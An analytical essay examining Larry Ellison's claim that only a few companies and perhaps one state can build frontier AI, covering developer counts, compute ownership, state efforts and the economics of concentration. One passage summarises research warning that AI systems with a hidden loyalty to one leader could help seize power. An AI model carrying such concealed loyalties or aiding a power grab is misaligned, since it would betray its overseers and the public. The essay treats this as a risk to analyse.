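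Ellison goes further in the transcript of his October keynote, *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), where he says companies are spending "vast fortunes" on training models with public internet data, and that using the models is a much larger opportunity. To reach their peak value, he says, models also need access to private data, much of which sits in Oracle's databases. Oracle gives models this access through retrieval-augmented generation, in which its software searches a company's records for material relevant to a question and passes it to the model. The model can then use the records without having trained on them. According to the company's published slides (Oracle, 2025), customers can choose among models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta.

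On the 10 December 2025 call, Ellison repeated that reasoning over private data would be an even larger business than training. Press reports attribute a stronger statement to the same call. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data* quotes him as saying that the leading models are "all basically the same" and are therefore "becoming commoditized so quickly". IBTimes UK's *Larry Ellison Says AI Race Will be Led by Those with Access* words the quotation slightly differently.

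The December call is the wrong source for the quotation, since neither version appears in Ellison's prepared remarks or his answer to an analyst in the transcript, Oracle's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. The transcript garbles the names of Oracle's executives, so software evidently produced it, but software that gets names wrong is unlikely to drop several sentences without a trace. The idea was already circulating on X by 20 December, according to Blockchain News' *Larry Ellison Says AI Models Are a Commodity*. The quotation may be a paraphrase of the October keynote, where Ellison said that the models had all trained on the same internet data but did not conclude that they were commodities, or he may have said it somewhere else.

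A $100 billion entry price doesn't rule out AI models being interchangeable, because companies in other industries also spend heavily to make interchangeable products. Makers of memory chips spend billions on factories, though buyers can easily swap their chips for a rival's. Few companies can afford to enter, and those that do often earn thin profits. Blockchain News reports that the investor Edward Dowd has made this point about AI, arguing that returns in a commodity business tend to fall towards the cost of capital.

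A high entry price can therefore survive if the leading models are interchangeable with one another, but not for long if they are also interchangeable with models that cost a hundredth as much, because customers would buy the cheaper ones. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. Yet Anthropic's customers were still paying for most of its enormous spending, so they evidently thought the difference was worth something.

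Oracle would benefit from interchangeable models, since customers who can switch between them have more reason to value the database that holds their records. Other Oracle executives have also made this argument. Dina (2026), in *Oracle's Mark Hura*, reports that Hura told a Paris conference in July that a company's advantage lies in its private data, not in the model it buys. However, Oracle still needs the training race. Ellison did not speak on the June 2026 earnings call, but Oracle attributed its growing backlog that month to demand for both training and inference.

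Ellison spoke again at Oracle's annual conference in October 2026, mainly about the benefits of AI. *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich* (Hale, 2026) reports that he predicted a "universal high income" and said governments would have to change. *החזון של אורקל* (Hebrew for "Oracle's vision"; Or-El, 2026) describes his proposal that robots do the work and governments tax the value they produce to pay people. This would share the wealth AI creates without changing the number of companies building frontier models.

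## How few companies and states can compete

Ellison's forecast was about the concentration of AI development, which depends on how many companies or states can build a frontier model. AI can also be concentrated in compute, which depends on who owns the chips, and in access, which depends on who may use the finished models.

OpenAI is one of very few developers at the frontier, yet around a billion people use its products, according to Epoch AI, and it runs them mostly on chips rented from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

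Access to frontier models can also shrink without any change in who develops them or how much compute they have. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, even one living in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, so customers lost two of the most capable models in one evening. Two weeks later the government told Anthropic it could redeploy Mythos.

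### Counting the developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. With a three-month limit, Anthropic and OpenAI qualified in early December 2026, and Google probably did. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at its release. Google released a new Gemini 4 model in November. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro just missed the limit by Raschka's measure. A six-month limit includes both Moonshot and Amazon.

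Scores on Epoch AI's capability index give a fuller count, but only for models released by mid-June 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. The table uses that rate to convert each developer's gap into months. It also shows Epoch AI's median estimates of how much compute the American developers were using, measured in H100 chips.

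| Developer | Best score, mid-June 2026 | Months behind the leader | Compute used, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | 1.74 million H100s |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.2 | 1.19 million |
| Google | 155.1 | 5.3 | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 154.6 | 5.8 | 1.00 million |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 6.9 | No estimate |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7.3 | No estimate |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 8.5 | No estimate |
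| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 9.9 | No estimate |
| xAI | 148.9 | 10.6 | 0.62 million |

A three-month limit leaves two developers. Six months gives four, nine months gives seven, and a year gives at least nine.

The lags in months are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the open-weight models' four-month lag as an average of eight points, which would equal nearly seven months of progress at the long-run trend. The scores also have wide margins of error, and Google's range overlaps with OpenAI's. Any count on a single day also puts developers that are between releases at a disadvantage, as Google was in June, when its best-scoring model was four months old.

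The field was much smaller in 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall in *Concentrating Intelligence* that GPT-4 had a clear lead when they first drafted the paper that September. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. Surpassing an older model is easier than keeping up with the newest ones, but the leading developers had also drawn closer together. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only about 58% of the time. GPT-4 topped the capability index for about a year, but Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for much more than three months.

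Ellison's "handful" is accurate for the developers closest to the lead. It is questionable if developers up to nine months behind are included, and wrong if the limit is a year. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek joined this wider group while spending far less than $100 billion.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Compute is more concentrated by country than development is. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one when it began operating. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. Measured in H100s, the American systems came to 850,000, the Chinese to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000. (That puts the United States almost eight times ahead of China, not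 "almost 9 times" as the paper has it.)

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and a single large addition could shift the shares. Pilz and colleagues gave no shares by company because coverage varies between companies. They captured about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. They trust the national shares more because they checked them against other data, but they could not tell whether China's share had really reached 40% in early 2022 or whether they had missed systems elsewhere.

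Epoch AI has since estimated ownership by company from chip sales, which avoids having to find each data centre. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. These figures can't be used to update the national shares, because *AI Chip Owners* does not record where the chips are. Its category for China covers sales to companies based there, not state ownership, and leaves out smuggled chips.

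Most of the companies that own the chips do not train the best models on them. The five American developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100s' worth of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used about 38% to 50% of it. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and much else.

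That leaves room for a newcomer to rent capacity, but perhaps not for long. In a simple illustrative projection from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. It reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. An entrant with $100 billion might then struggle to find enough chips at any price. Chip production would have to speed up to prevent this, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

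### Whether one state can compete

Ellison never named the "nation state" he had in mind. A government could build a frontier model itself, fund or host private developers, or buy a national cloud, meaning data centres that run under its country's rules. Only a government that builds a model competes in Ellison's sense.

None of the nine developers in the table is a government, though governments owned the largest AI supercomputers until recently. In June 2023 the largest was Frontier, a US Department of Energy machine with hardware worth about $600 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with hardware worth about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Its true share is probably lower, since governments disclose more than companies do.

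China is the state most likely to compete. Four of the nine developers are Chinese, but all four are companies, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. The state has put its largest sums into chipmaking. Korinek and Vipra give its latest fund as $47.5 billion, a little under half of Ellison's entry price, and that money pays for chip factories rather than models. Money may not be China's main constraint. American export controls keep out the best chips, so Chinese developers have to use weaker ones, which makes large systems more expensive and limits how many they can build.

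Pilz and colleagues list Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among governments investing in AI infrastructure at home, but judge most such projects small compared with the leading American systems. The largest Gulf plans are exceptions. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced that it would build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre to be operated by OpenAI and Oracle. At the American Stargate's price of $50 billion a gigawatt, it would cost half of Ellison's $100 billion entry price. But the data centre will run OpenAI's model, and the United States can stop the project by withholding chips.

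The European Union, which is not a nation state, had no developer among the leaders in either 2024 or 2026. Its Chips Act of 2023 allocated €43 billion to semiconductors. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI. At Stargate's price per gigawatt, the fund would pay for less than half a gigawatt. Epoch AI projected that the largest American technology companies would spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026.

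Many more governments can afford a national cloud, which Oracle sells, than can afford to enter the frontier race. On the call where Ellison gave the $100 billion figure, Safra Catz listed Oracle's "sovereign" and national security regions among its products, along with Alloy, which lets a partner run Oracle's cloud under its own name. She said Oracle had 85 cloud regions of all kinds in operation and another 77 planned, according to MarketBeat's transcript. A government that buys a national cloud controls where its data is stored and where its models run, but it is still a customer rather than a competitor in the race because it relies on Oracle for the software and on another supplier for the models.

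"Maybe 1 nation state" is therefore most accurate as a claim about countries, with China as the one rival to the United States. No government has yet paid to build its own frontier model. A large government could afford $20 billion to $25 billion a year, so the price alone does not explain this. China lacks chips, and Europe has no leading developer to fund. The June order also shows that a government can control a frontier model without building one.

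### What follows from having few developers

Korinek and Vipra give an economic reason to expect few developers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each answer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $25 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Then at most four developers can break even, or two if the required spending doubles and the market doesn't grow.

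The market has grown, though, and Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether costs or revenue would rise faster. Anthropic alone had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly three times what a developer would need each quarter on Ellison's slower timetable. But its costs had risen just as quickly, so higher revenue has not yet enabled more developers to compete.

Companies can compete hard even when there are only a few of them. Competition economists have long warned against inferring market power from market shares alone, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Shapiro's point that a company may gain share by being more efficient. Korinek and Vipra found in 2024 that the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They also noted that xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and took this as a sign that the market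 was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

This argument depends on the entry price being high relative to the size of the market, so a $10 billion price would have the same effect in a market a tenth as large. Korinek and Vipra also think the leader could extend its lead by using its own model to build the next one, which could happen even if the entry price were low. Leads have been short since GPT-4, which is evidence against this so far, but people still did much of the research in that period.

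*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could make it easier to seize political power. Anyone who seizes a state by force has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to one leader, if somebody has hidden such a loyalty in them, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable ones. Exclusive access is easier to get when only a handful of developers are in the race.

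Rivals a few months behind offer some protection, because such a short lead gives a plotter little time. They offer less if progress speeds up enough for a few months to be decisive, or if a developer keeps its best model private, so that public rankings don't show its lead. Government control is also an uncertain safeguard, because an official who can switch off a company's model can restrain that company, but heads of government are among the people who might misuse such a system. A developer far ahead of the others would be just as dangerous if its model had been cheap to build. A high price, such as $100 billion, matters only because it limits how many rivals there are to catch up.

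A small number of developers could also be easier to govern. A regulator can inspect five companies more closely than fifty, and five are more likely to keep an agreement because each can watch the others. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that policies to increase competition could conflict with policies to reduce risk. The June order shows how quickly a government can act when it has only one company to deal with.

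The directive to Anthropic also shows the limits of regulating a few companies. The government acted after researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and Anthropic replied that other companies' models could find the same weakness. The directive doesn't cover those models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A few very large companies may also have more influence over their regulator than many small ones would. The argument that a small field is easier to regulate depends more on Ellison's $100 billion figure than the other arguments do, and it holds only if companies following the leaders must also spend that much. Because of Moonshot's models, a regulator would already have to reach more than a handful of American companies.

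Advocates of open models accept that few developers may build frontier models, but they want more people to benefit from them. Korinek and Vipra point out that because copying a trained model costs almost nothing, giving it away benefits users most and lets others adapt it. For closed models, they suggest rules like those that require electricity companies to offer similar customers the same service at the same price. These rules would apply regardless of what the model cost to build.

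Open models depend on somebody choosing to pay for them. Meta could give Llama away because its income came from advertising, but it offered Muse Spark, its best model in the June scores, only through its own service. Running a very large open model also takes chips that most people don't have, and because anyone can adapt an open model, anyone can misuse it.

Public compute, meaning government-funded data centres open to researchers, would help with the chip shortage. Korinek and Vipra suggest more public funding for university researchers, citing the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Universities can study and adapt existing models for far less than $100 billion. A government that wanted to train a competitor to Fable or GPT in its public data centres would have to pay the full $100 billion Ellison cites, without revenue from a billion customers to offset it.
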